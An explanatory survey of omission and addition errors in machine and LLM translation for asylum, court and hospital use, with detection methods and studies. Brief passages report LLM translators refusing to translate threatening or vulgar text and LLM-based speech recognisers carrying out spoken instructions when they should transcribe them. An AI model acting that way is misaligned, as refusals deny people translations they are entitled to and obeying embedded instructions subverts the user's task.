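# Omissions and additions in machine translation for asylum, court and hospital use

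## What omissions and additions are and why translation systems make them

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text or speech from one language into another. Asylum offices, courts and hospitals all deal with people whose language no one present speaks, and a translation tool is usually available. An omission is content in the original that is missing from the translation, and an addition is content in the translation that has no basis in the original. Current systems write fluently even when they omit or add content, so someone who reads only the translation has little reason to suspect an error.

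Small omissions and additions can have serious consequences in these settings. An asylum claim rests largely on the applicant's own account, and if "by the police" is left out of a sentence about a beating, the translation describes an ordinary crime instead of persecution by the state. An added date may contradict a later interview and make an honest applicant appear to be lying. In court, leaving "within 30 days" out of a notice can cause someone to lose the right to reply, and adding "deliberately" to a witness statement may make it describe a different offence. In hospital, the omitted or added words may be a dose, an allergy or the word "not".

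### One sentence, four errors

The source is the text to be translated, such as this invented instruction: "Do not take this medicine for more than three days." The translation is whatever a system or a person produces from it. Four faulty translations follow, given in English for convenience.

| Error | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Omission | Take this medicine for more than three days. |
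| Addition | Do not take this medicine for more than three days unless the pain continues. |
| Mistranslation | Do not take this medicine for more than three weeks. |
| Hallucination | The clinic is open from Monday to Friday. |

A mistranslation renders the source content with a different meaning. A hallucination is a severe addition, in which all or part of the translation is unrelated to the source. All four examples are critical errors, meaning errors that could have health, safety, legal or financial consequences. The hallucination is probably the least dangerous, because a patient expects a medicine label to mention medicine and is more likely to notice the error. The "unless" clause is harder to notice because a real label might well contain it. Omitting words other than "not" can also be dangerous. Without the time limit, the sentence reads "Do not take this medicine", which is just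 as fluent, and a patient who followed it would go untreated.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) notes that no standard classification exists and reserves the term for severe errors detached from the source. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, exclude outputs that are merely too short or that copy the source. *M²PO* (2025) counts any fabricated content. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, use a much broader definition that includes empty outputs, refusals and text in the wrong language. By that definition, Gemma-2-2B, a small model, hallucinates in 19% of its English–Chinese translations and 42% of its English–Arabic ones.

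Outside translation, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "hallucination" in yet another sense, for content that is false, contradictory or fabricated. A translation is judged against its source rather than the facts, so if a witness lies, a correct translation must include the lie.

From here on, "hallucination" means only the severe case. A smaller unsupported insertion is an addition, and an empty output is an omission. Figures from studies with broader definitions include a note on what was counted.

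### How content goes missing

Two kinds of system matter here. A neural machine translation (NMT) system is a neural network that its developers train specifically to translate, such as the engines long behind Google Translate. An LLM translator is a general large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, that a user prompts to translate. Both usually write from left to right, one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, given the source x and the words it has already written. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of those steps:

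$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

A translation's score is the product of the probabilities the model gives its words. Each probability is below 1, so the score shrinks with every extra word. Suppose the model gives each correct word a probability of 0.7, because the probability at every step is split among several good wordings. A ten-word translation then scores about 0.028 and a twenty-word translation about 0.0008. The vocabulary also includes a marker that ends the output. If the model gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the first step, the empty translation scores higher than the correct twenty-word one.

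In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search procedure guaranteed to find a model's single most probable translation, and ran it on 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. With a larger and better model, the figure was still 25.8%. Long sentences were affected most, and nearly every sentence above 40 tokens (words or word pieces) had an empty translation as its most probable one. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable ones were still only about a third to a half of its length, so the bias was towards short outputs in general.

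Deployed NMT systems relied on beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial translations at each step and discards the rest. With ten candidates, it produced no empty translations, but only because it missed the model's top-scoring output for more than half the sentences. The 51.8% therefore describes how the model scored translations in 2019, not how often users lost text. Developers also commonly divide the score by the length of the output. This restored normal lengths in Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, though they regarded it as a patch on a model that had never properly learned to cover the source text.

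Training errors may not be the whole explanation. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfect model would rank an empty translation as most probable if its training data contained a trace of junk. A long sentence has a huge number of acceptable translations that share the probability, so each can be less probable than the single empty string. In the paper's tests, the empty string was the most probable output for 57.7% of sentences in a Chinese–English model. The same was true for 70.7% of ordinary, non-translation prompts in the general language model LLaMA-7B, and for 16% and 7.7% in two versions tuned to follow instructions. Chat systems mostly draw their words at random in proportion to probability, so an output with one chance in a thousand turns up about once in a thousand tries, even if it is the most probable single output.

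The same arithmetic favours a translation that skips a clause, as long as the words on either side of the gap join smoothly. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. *Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation* (2026) examined the 50 worst translations from each of several systems and found that 48% of those from mT5-small, a small trained model, were too short, while almost none from LLM translators were. Yet *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of recent LLMs on Buddhist texts in Pali, found that omission or truncation was the most common major error among the translations that diverged most from the others. Most of the 52 cases came from a single model, Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any kind in that set.

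### How content gets added

The formula conditions each new word on the source and the words already written. Errors start when the words already written outweigh the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each contributes to a prediction, as shares that add up to 1. The source's share fell as the sentence went on, which is reasonable because late in a sentence there is less left to decide and more grammar to keep consistent. But when they started the translation with the opening of an unrelated sentence, even a single word of it, the source's share dropped sharply at every later position, so one wrong word can be enough to make the model continue the text already written instead of translating.

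A mismatch between training and use makes this worse. During training, an NMT model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it works from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. Voita and colleagues found that models affected by this mismatch relied more on their own earlier words. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes the effect inside the network. In a sound translation, the source words that influence the output change as the translation proceeds, while in a hallucinated one the influence barely changes and stays concentrated at the start of the source sentence.

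Generating a translation step by step can produce output in the wrong language. A French–German system may give a very low probability to an English first word, according to *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024). Once that word is in place, though, further English words are highly likely, so the whole English sentence can outscore the German one.

Some added content comes directly from bad training data. Developers collect millions of sentence pairs from the web by automatic matching, and some of the pairs are not translations of each other. Raunak and colleagues tested the effect by mixing 21,000 deliberately mismatched pairs into 160,000 German–English ones. In one version, 21 English sentences appeared a thousand times each, paired with a different German sentence each time. The resulting model translated a remark about an unpleasant situation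 as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". When the German sentences were repeated and the English ones varied, the model produced repetitive text about the US and the past two decades. The mismatched pairs made up a large share of the data, about 12%, and the model was small. Still, the experiment shows that such pairs can cause these errors, which a search through a commercial system's mistakes could not show.

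The same researchers also compared 100 training sentences that their models had memorised with 100 random ones. Adding a common word to the start of each sentence caused hallucinations for 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones. Stray words at the start of an input are common in dictated or hastily typed text.

### What LLM translators do differently

LLM translators now handle difficult text better than the older engines do. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that at least eight of ten displayed systems had failed, each with specific pass rules. On a text-only subset, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40% and Google Translate about 2%. Because contributors chose the examples for their difficulty, these pass rates are useful for comparing systems but not for estimating the error rate on an ordinary discharge letter. LLMs that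 graded the translations without the rules were also misled by fluency, and mostly rated the leading systems' output as good even when it had failed.

The kinds of error have also changed. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues tested ChatGPT in March 2023 for *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) and found little of the endless repetition typical of NMT. Its errors were instead output in the wrong language, too much text, or a statement that it could not translate. Most of the hallucinations they provoked with small changes to spelling and capitalisation disappeared when they asked again.

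*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026), by two researchers at the translation company Language Weaver, gives the fullest description of these habits. It calls them all "overgeneration" and sorts them by how far the output strays from the source. At one extreme, models still repeat themselves, as when one produced the Italian for "wait" dozens of times. Next are outputs almost wholly detached from the source, including refusals and commentary. Given "1/3" to translate into Japanese, one model explained that a fraction needs no translation, then gave one. Milder cases contain the translation plus leftover chat, such as "Certainly!" or "Translation into Italian:". The mildest are correct translations with an extra word or two.

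The models that Vasileva and Sim examined refused to translate text over vulgar language, threatening language and copyrighted material. This matters in legal work, where an asylum applicant may quote a death threat or a witness may repeat an insult word for word. A refusal is at least visible to the person who asked for the translation.

Additions of only a word or two are the bigger problem. One English source sentence referred to "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation said the program was North Korea's. A reader would pass over this addition because North Korea is often mentioned alongside those words, which makes it plausible. In another example, a sea view became a breathtaking sea view. Among 197 English–Italian segments that professional translators had commented on, Vasileva and Sim identified 22 with small additions like these. Their word-alignment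 checker, which looks for two or more consecutive words with no counterpart in the source, found 17 of the 22 but also raised 59 false alarms.

Three of those false alarms were strictly what translators call explicitation, where the translation spells out something the source leaves implicit. Vasileva and Sim found more cases in newer LLMs' translations of a different test set, where "NSW" became New South Wales and the British "A&E" became the Italian for emergency room. Good human translators do this all the time. Such words have a basis in the source and are not additions in the sense used here. However, whether an expansion is acceptable depends on the setting. Vasileva and Sim count one model's rendering of "Al's was around the corner" as "Al's shop was around the corner" as correct and helpful, but in a witness statement, whether Al's was a shop or a home might be the point in dispute.

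Grammar also forces systems to add some words. Colloquial Sinhala can leave out the person who acts where English requires one, so *Fact over Fiction* (2026) treats the agents that systems insert as valid. The insertion may be unavoidable, but the system still has to choose who acted, and that choice can change an allegation from "they hit me" to "he hit me".

Many translation failures in the model Gemma-2-2B came from never starting the task, which is a different fault from misreading a sentence. Wu and colleagues isolated a few internal signals in the model that mark the start of a translation task. Amplifying one of them cut the rate of failures, which they define broadly, from 19% to about 10% for English–Chinese. Switching off a group of these signals raised the rate by 48 percentage points. The model is very small by current standards, and the signals did not carry over to a different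 model family.

### Low-resource languages

Somali, Pashto, Dari and many other languages spoken by asylum seekers are low-resource, meaning there is little translated text to train on. Voita and colleagues trained the same kind of model on between 1 million and 30 million English–French sentence pairs and found that models trained on less data relied less on the source text. Each bad sentence pair also makes up a larger share of a small training set.

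Guerreiro and colleagues measured hallucinations in M2M-100, a family of NMT models that covers 100 languages. For low-resource languages paired with English, the three models hallucinated in 11% to 15% of translations on average, compared with at most 0.025% for high-resource languages. A few language pairs with very high rates raised the low-resource averages, and the medians were 1.4% to 2.9%. Hallucinations in low-resource languages were more often fluent text unrelated to the source, while those in better-resourced languages were mostly visible repetition. Some hallucinations were toxic, including more than one in eight of those in Tamil, and the researchers found sentences identical to the toxic outputs in the web data used to build the training set.

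The hallucination rate also varied with the direction of translation. The smallest M2M model hallucinated in 6.2% of translations from English and 1.8% of translations into English. In an English-speaking country, hospital instructions are translated from English and asylum seekers' testimony is translated into English. Medical text fared no worse than Wikipedia text in the same study.

The best current LLM translators have improved on these older models for many languages, but serious failures remain for the least resourced. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (January 2026) covers LLM translation from several such languages into English. It found that hallucinations were common across models for Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Medical conversations were especially prone to them, in many cases from beginning to end. Some of the output was random,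 some stayed on topic but departed from the sentence, and some translated the sentence and then added more text. For *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), people checked five LLMs' translations for Sylheti, a language close to Bangla. They marked about 15% to 17% as hallucinated with standard prompts and 13% to 14% with a prompt that contained dialect guidance. These figures include ordinary mistranslations, because the checkers also marked any output that was inconsistent in meaning.

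### Speech, and live interpreting

A spoken conversation usually passes through three programs. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, a translation system turns that text into the other language, and a synthetic voice reads the result aloud. Each program takes the output of the one before it as given. If speech recognition drops a "not", the translation will lack it too, even if the translation system makes no mistakes.

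Speech recognition can also introduce omissions and additions. It sometimes produces fluent text unrelated to the speech (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, 2026). Newer recognisers built on LLMs may also delete whole stretches of speech, translate when they should transcribe, or carry out an instruction instead of writing it down (*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, 2026).

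*PiDA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors from Vietnamese speech into English text. In one sentence the recogniser transcribed *ít* (little) as *ích* (useful), and "with little or no effect" became "usefully or without effect". Over the whole test set, translations of correct transcripts scored 33 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. Translating recogniser output instead lowered the score by 6.8 points with the better recogniser and 10.6 with the weaker one, a loss of between a fifth and a third. Dropped or inserted words did more damage per error than words confused with similar-sounding ones.

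A speech recogniser can have a tolerable average score and still get a crucial word wrong. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with one that sounded similar. The system that received the transcript then answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

Some newer models translate speech directly, without first transcribing it, but they still make errors. *Audio Interaction Model* (2026) classed 82% of one such model's poor English–Chinese outputs as hallucinations of meaning and the rest as omissions, leftover English or broken Chinese. Direct models may also leave no transcript to check afterwards.

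People have time to check a written translation, because the source stays on the page and a second reader can compare the two texts. In live interpreting, the words are gone as soon as they are spoken, and a synthetic voice reads an invented clause as smoothly as a real one. But both speakers are present, so a puzzled answer can expose an error that would go unnoticed in a leaflet the patient takes home.

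Timing also affects omissions and additions. A simultaneous system starts translating before the speaker has finished, but in languages such as Japanese and Turkish the verb and its negation typically come at the end of the sentence. *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2024) studied a model that starts translating after one source word and found that its hallucinated words depended more on the translation so far than its non-hallucinated words did. A system that waits for the speaker to pause has the whole sentence to work from, but it slows the conversation.

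## The HalOmi dataset: counting omissions and hallucinations sentence by sentence

To count omissions and additions, someone who reads both languages has to compare each translation with its source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) built the *HalOmi* dataset by having professional translators do this for 2,865 translations in 18 language directions. The translators labelled each sentence and marked the exact words that were missing or unsupported.

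The researchers, at Meta, paired English with five high-resource languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). They also included Spanish–Yoruba, for which the translation model had no direct training examples. They tested every pair in both directions.

All the translations came from one NMT model, the 600-million-parameter version of Meta's NLLB-200. It is the smallest in its family, and Dale and colleagues picked it because it was the most popular and probably the most error-prone. They also stopped it from repeating any run of four tokens, which prevents most of the endless repetition typical of NMT.

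### The labels

The translators rated hallucinations and omissions separately, on the same scale.

| Severity | Words that are omitted, or unrelated to the source |
|---|---|
| Word-level | One or two |
| Partial | Three or more, but not all |
| Full | All, or all but one or two |

HalOmi uses "hallucination" for all three levels, so its word-level hallucinations are what the previous section called additions. To tell a hallucinated word from a mistranslated one, the translators asked whether the word shared a general category of meaning with a source word, whether the two had any semantic connection, and whether they could think of a reasonable explanation for the link. If all three answers were no, they counted the word as hallucinated.

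The scale measures the length of an error, not the harm it could do. Dropping "not" from a medicine label falls in HalOmi's mildest category of omission, while dropping a four-word greeting from a letter counts as a partial omission, which is rated more serious.

Each language had two translators, who first had to pass a 15-item test. The test contained nine hallucinations, five mistranslations and one incomprehensible sentence, but no item meant specifically to test omissions. One translator labelled the data and the other reviewed the labels. Dale and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed, and the reviewer's judgements were not independent because the reviewer had already seen the first translator's labels. It is therefore unclear how much the labels depend on who did the labelling, especially for omissions. The researchers removed garbled output and output in the wrong language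 because readers can see that something is wrong with it.

### What the rates mean for ordinary use

In every direction, at least 3% of the translations contained a hallucination and at least 17% contained an omission. At least 1% were full hallucinations, and at least 5% were full omissions. These percentages are far higher than a user of the same model should expect, because Dale and colleagues deliberately looked for translations with errors.

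HalOmi contains translations of clean test sentences and, for most translation directions, of noisier comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The researchers scored the translations with existing error detectors, then selected some purely at random, some at random but with suspicious scores more likely to be picked, and some because their scores were the worst. The purely random selection supplied 747 of the 2,865 translations, about 26%.

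For comparison, *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) cites earlier hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2% on text similar to the training data, and says a good model on clean text should be near the bottom of that range. HalOmi's random portion has only about 40 sentences per direction, too few to check this for any one direction. Even if none of them contained a hallucination, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

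The sampling also complicates comparisons between directions. Low-resource pairs had more hallucinations than high-resource ones, as expected, and Spanish–Yoruba was about as bad as the other low-resource pairs. Translation into English produced more hallucinations than translation from English in the high-resource pairs, but fewer in the low-resource pairs. Dale and colleagues suggest studying the role of English in the model's training data, but the mix of texts may explain part of the difference. The translations from Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba into English include no discussion-page comments, while those from English into the same languages do. For four of the five high-resource pairs, the into-English set contains more of the worst-scoring comments. HalOmi is therefore not good evidence for an asylum office or a hospital that one direction is safer than the other.

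Data collected for a different purpose gives a better idea of how common omissions were in ordinary text. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) used news translations from a 2020 competition that human raters had checked without first selecting suspicious ones. The raters marked an omission in 12% of 8,508 English–German segments (mostly single sentences) and 24% of 13,995 Chinese–English ones, but additions in only 5% and 2%. Omissions were clearly more common than additions, though many were harmless and the systems are now old.

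### Three ways to detect errors without a human translation

Checking every sentence by hand defeats much of the purpose of machine translation, so researchers want programs that pick out the sentences a person should check. Dale and colleagues tested several that need only the source, the translation and, in some cases, access to the translation model.

The simplest measures the model's own confidence, as the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave the T tokens of the translation:

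$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

A score of 0 would mean complete certainty at every step, and more negative scores mean less confidence. A hallucination should have a low score if the model had low confidence in how to translate the source.

The second method uses the share that the source sentence contributed to each output word, which a program called ALTI estimates from the model's internal calculations. A low average share suggests a hallucination. Dale and colleagues also reversed the calculation to estimate how much each source word contributed to the translation, and they call this version ALTIᵀ. If many source words contributed almost nothing, the translation has probably left something out.

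The third method ignores the translation model. A separate program, such as LaBSE, converts a sentence in any of many languages into a long list of numbers, or vector, and its training places sentences with the same meaning close together. The detector converts the source into a vector u and the translation into a vector v, then computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

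A value near 1 means the sentences are close in meaning, at least as LaBSE represents it.

Five English–Spanish examples from HalOmi show how the scores behave. Higher is better in every column.

| Translation | Confidence | Source share of output (ALTI) | Use of source words (ALTIᵀ) | Similarity (LaBSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ordinary sentence | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Correct, a single rare name | −2.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
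| Hallucination: a time stamp becomes a sentence about a social security bill | −2.40 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Omission: the second of two sentences is missing | −0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Omission: "in a way" is missing | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The hallucination scores badly on almost every measure, although the model was even less confident about the correctly translated name. The omission is more worrying, because the model was slightly more confident in that translation than in the correct one in the first row. The Spanish omits a whole sentence, which described how a tomb found in 1922 had survived almost undisturbed. Only the low use of source words is a clear sign of the omission, and in the last row that score looks normal too.

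### Which detectors worked, and why omissions are harder

Dale and colleagues compared pairs of translations with different severity labels and calculated the proportion of pairs that each detector ranked correctly. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. For omissions, they used only translations without hallucinations, so that detecting hallucinations could not raise a detector's score. The averages over all 18 directions were as follows.

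| Detector | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Source share of output (ALTI) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Use of source words (ALTIᵀ) | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Similarity (LaBSE) | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Confidence was the most consistent of these for detecting hallucinations but nearly useless for detecting omissions, because it scores the words in the translation, which may all be correct even when something is missing. The ordinary source share has the same problem. Detecting an omission requires starting from the source and finding the parts with no counterpart in the translation, which is why ALTIᵀ did best at this.

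Similarity compares the whole source with the whole translation, but a short omission barely changes the vector of a long sentence. Leaving out a short phrase may also be good translation. In one of Vamvas and Sennrich's examples, the German translation of "in the next few days" has no separate word for "few", and their rater judged that it did not need one. A detector that flagged every source word without a counterpart would flag many good translations.

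The similarity method was much less reliable for low-resource languages. When Dale and colleagues scored hallucinations and omissions together, LaBSE averaged 0.83 for high-resource directions and 0.67 for low-resource ones, with only 0.57 for Kashmiri into English. LaBSE and similar programs were trained on little text in these languages, so their scores don't reliably show whether two sentences match. Model confidence was weaker than LaBSE for high-resource directions but barely changed for low-resource ones, at 0.69 and 0.67. BLASER-QE, a program trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning, did better than both, at 0.85 and 0.79.

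This is a practical problem for the languages that asylum offices often need. The methods that work most reliably without special training require access to the translation model's internal values, but a caseworker or nurse using an ordinary translation app sees only the text.

HalOmi also showed that a detector can do well on one language pair and fail on others. A method based on attention, the model's internal weighting of source words, had performed strongly on a German–English dataset. Across HalOmi's 18 directions, it scored 0.53 for hallucinations, little better than guessing, but 0.70 for omissions.

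A detector's score on artificial errors is a poor guide to how it will rank against others in use. To produce such errors, Dale and colleagues made a second set of translations with a version of the model whose connection to the source they had weakened. On these, ALTI scored higher than model confidence at detecting hallucinations, 0.83 to 0.72, but on natural errors confidence scored higher, 0.79 to 0.74. For omissions, ALTIᵀ scored 0.77 on natural errors and 0.62 on artificial ones.

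Results on HalOmi may make the detectors look somewhat better than they are. The researchers used several of them to choose which translations to label, so an error that none of them flagged was unlikely to be included outside the quarter chosen at random.

### Contrastive conditioning

Vamvas and Sennrich had published a different way to find omissions a year earlier, which they call contrastive conditioning. It does not need access to the system that produced the translation, because a translation model can compute how probable a translation is for a given source even if another system wrote it. If the translation is more probable given a shortened source than given the full one, the phrase removed from the source is probably missing from the translation.

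Suppose a system translates "Please exit the plane after landing" into German as *Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug*, which means only "Please exit the plane". The check works like this:

1. A grammar parser splits the source into phrases, here including "the plane" and "after landing".
2. The program deletes one phrase at a time, which produces a set of shortened sources.
3. A public translation model computes the average log-probability of the German sentence, first given the full source and then given each shortened one.
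4. If deleting a phrase raises the score, the program flags that phrase as a likely omission.

The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. "End" is the marker that closes the output, and the score is the average of the six natural logarithms.

| Source given to the model | Bitte | verlassen | Sie | das | Flugzeug | End | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please exit the plane after landing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.67 |
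| Please exit the plane | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.19 |
| Please exit after landing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −1.11 |

With the full source, the model gives a low probability to stopping after *Flugzeug* (plane), because the German for "after landing" should come next. Without "after landing" in the source, stopping there becomes more likely. The score rises from −0.67 to −0.19, and the program flags the phrase. Deleting "the plane" lowers the score, because the German words for it no longer have a basis in the source. The program therefore correctly treats that phrase as translated.

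To find additions, the program reverses the translation direction. Suppose the source is only "Please exit the plane", but the German ends with *nach der Landung* (after landing). A German–English model scores the source, first given the full German sentence and then given shortened versions of it. With the full sentence, the score is −0.7 because the English lacks "after landing". With *nach der Landung* deleted, the score rises to −0.2, so the program flags those words as an addition (these numbers are also invented). Vamvas and Sennrich could have kept the original direction and scored the shortened translations, but deleting words often makes a sentence ungrammatical, and the model might have given it a low score for that reason alone.

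To avoid false alarms, the published version skips many small words and tests only phrases that contain a noun, main verb, adjective, number, adverb or interjection. It tests "by the police" and "within 30 days", but skips the English "not" on its own because the parser's grammar scheme classes it as a particle. Someone who adapted the method for medicine labels would need to change that.

Vamvas and Sennrich tested the method on the 2020 news translations, after excluding segments with several sentences or possibly incomplete labels. Precision is the share of flagged segments that contained the error, and recall is the share of segments with the error that the method flagged. The last column gives the share of all tested segments that contained the error, which is also the precision random flagging would achieve.

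| Error and language pair | Precision | Recall | Share of segments with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions, English–German | 22% | 19% | 10% |
| Omissions, Chinese–English | 26% | 62% | 18% |
| Additions, English–German | 4% | 15% | 3% |
| Additions, Chinese–English | 1.7% | 41% | 1.7% |

The method detects omissions better than chance, clearly so in German, but still misses most of the German cases. It is hardly better at finding additions than picking segments at random, and no better in Chinese–English. Vamvas and Sennrich say its practical use for additions is limited. Differences in sentence structure between the languages seem to be part of the reason.

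Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that people had missed. The German translation of one headline about the British "medical drug supply" mentioned only the medical supply. The program found the missing word, which three human raters had overlooked. Vamvas and Sennrich hired linguists to examine the flagged phrases, and they found that 36% of those in the source text for English–German were omissions and another 3% were badly translated in some other way.

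The linguists did not always agree on whether a flagged phrase was badly translated. Their agreement was 0.54 for English–German and 0.45 for Chinese–English on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on the reason for the problem, with kappas of 0.32 and 0.13. HalOmi's translators faced similar decisions, so these results make its missing agreement figure harder to dismiss.

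The study also shows that a detector trained on artificial omissions can miss most real ones. For comparison, Vamvas and Sennrich trained a detector on translations from which they had automatically removed phrases. It caught 97% of these artificial omissions in English–German, but only 6% of the real ones in the news translations.

### The 2026 Sinhala study

HalOmi and contrastive conditioning are now mainly of historical interest as tests of current systems, but recent work has some of the same problems. *Fact over Fiction*, a 2026 study by Navam Obeysekara and Nevidu Jayatilleke, looks at translation from Sinhala into English, which HalOmi does not cover. No one had labelled real errors for that pair, so the researchers made their own by taking correct English translations and swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites, exchanging subject and object, or having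 a model rewrite the sentence loosely. The study calls all of these errors hallucinations, though many are mistranslations in the terms used here. It has no label for omissions.

The researchers trained a detector on this material to judge each English word against the Sinhala source. A detector trained this way might learn only to recognise odd English, so they tested it on correct English sentences paired with the wrong Sinhala source. It flagged all of them, but only 4.5% of the correct sentences when they were paired with the right source, so it does compare the two languages.

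The trained detector was much better than the older methods at detecting artificial errors. It scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while model confidence and LaBSE similarity each scored 0.88. The best combination of the three that the researchers found gave no weight to confidence. HalOmi's results on artificial errors are a reason not to expect the same ranking on real errors.

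They then had eight NMT systems translate 1,485 real Sinhala sentences and counted how many translations each detector flagged. The trained detector flagged a translation if it flagged even one word in it. The confidence check flagged the least confident 30% of each system's output, and the similarity check flagged any translation that scored below 0.80.

| System | Flagged by trained detector | Of these, also low confidence | Of these, also low similarity | Flagged by trained detector alone |
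|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 600M | 51 | 28 | 7 | 22 |
| NLLB-200, 1.3B | 70 | 41 | 13 | 23 |
| mBART-50, many-to-one | 93 | 53 | 15 | 30 |
| M2M-100, 1.2B | 129 | 76 | 36 | 40 |
| mBART-50, many-to-many | 140 | 87 | 27 | 40 |
| M2M-100, 418M | 253 | 152 | 63 | 76 |
| mT5, tuned for Sinhala | 329 | 222 | 158 | 58 |
| OPUS-MT | 433 | 237 | 233 | 97 |

The share of translations flagged ranges from 3.4% for the smaller NLLB model, the one HalOmi used, to 29% for OPUS-MT. The researchers treat these figures as signs of relative risk, since nobody checked whether the flagged translations were wrong. The 3.4% flagged for the smaller NLLB model may include no real errors, because the detector flagged 4.5% of translations known to be correct.

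The overlap between detectors supports the same conclusion. More than half of the flagged OPUS-MT translations also had low similarity to the source, which makes serious errors likely. For the smaller NLLB model, only seven of 51 did. The other 44 could be false alarms or small errors that similarity scores miss, such as a changed number. The researchers looked through the results and found that the detector often wrongly flags harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", and subjects that English grammar requires a system to add.

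A hospital or court could not use such flag counts as error rates. It might use them to decide which translations a person should check first, but for strong systems that person would probably find nothing wrong in many of them.

### Counts for LLM translators

HalOmi is no longer much use for testing newer models for hallucinations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* that leading LLMs almost never hallucinate on it or on similar older datasets. To find errors that modern systems still make, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash translate about four million English texts into 11 high-resource languages, producing about 16 million translations. Three other LLMs checked these for hallucinations, and professional linguists reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed 5,435.

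In this bulk translation, the hallucination rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones. Short form entries and long witness statements are therefore at somewhat greater risk than an ordinary paragraph.

The definition includes untranslated text, the wrong language and repetition, but counts added content only if it introduces significant information with no basis in the source. In one case, a sentence about getting a television box for upstairs became, in Chinese, a sentence about buying it on Tmall, a shopping site. Additions like this made up 69% of the hallucinations from Qwen3-Max, while 69% of those from GPT-4o-mini were in the wrong language. Portuguese accounted for 1,025 of the confirmed cases and Chinese for only 51.

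The true rate is probably higher than the reported one, because the linguists saw only what the LLM judges had flagged. The judges agreed with the linguists on 94% of the confirmed additions, but that figure does not measure how many additions the judges missed.

Wu and colleagues gave the 5,435 difficult texts to 17 LLMs and found hallucination rates between 33% and 84%. As with HalOmi, these percentages describe hard cases. The gap between 0.24% and 33% comes almost entirely from how the researchers chose the texts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two of the three lowest rates, but they were also two of the three judges, so there is reason for some caution about their ranking.

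Small additions are still hard to detect in LLM output. Vasileva and Sim found LaBSE similarity inadequate for detecting the short, on-topic additions described in the previous section. Their trained quality model raised no false alarms on the same test but caught only four of the 22 additions. *M²PO* also tested two newer quality scores and an LLM's log-probability on HalOmi, and found all three unreliable for translations that covered roughly 30% to 80% of the source, the range in which partial errors are common.

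*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on hallucinations. It contains 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated words. Each pair has 8,000 to 10,000 examples, while HalOmi has fewer than 200 per direction.

Omissions have received less attention than hallucinations. Wu and colleagues have no category for them, so they would count a translation that dropped half a sentence as free of hallucinations. No one seems to have published a count of omissions by LLM translators on a comparable scale, even though older systems omitted text more often than they hallucinated.

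## Critical error detection and quality estimation from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions called shared tasks, set a task in which a program was given a source sentence and its machine translation and had to decide whether the translation contained a critical error. The task judged errors by their consequences rather than by their length, as HalOmi does.

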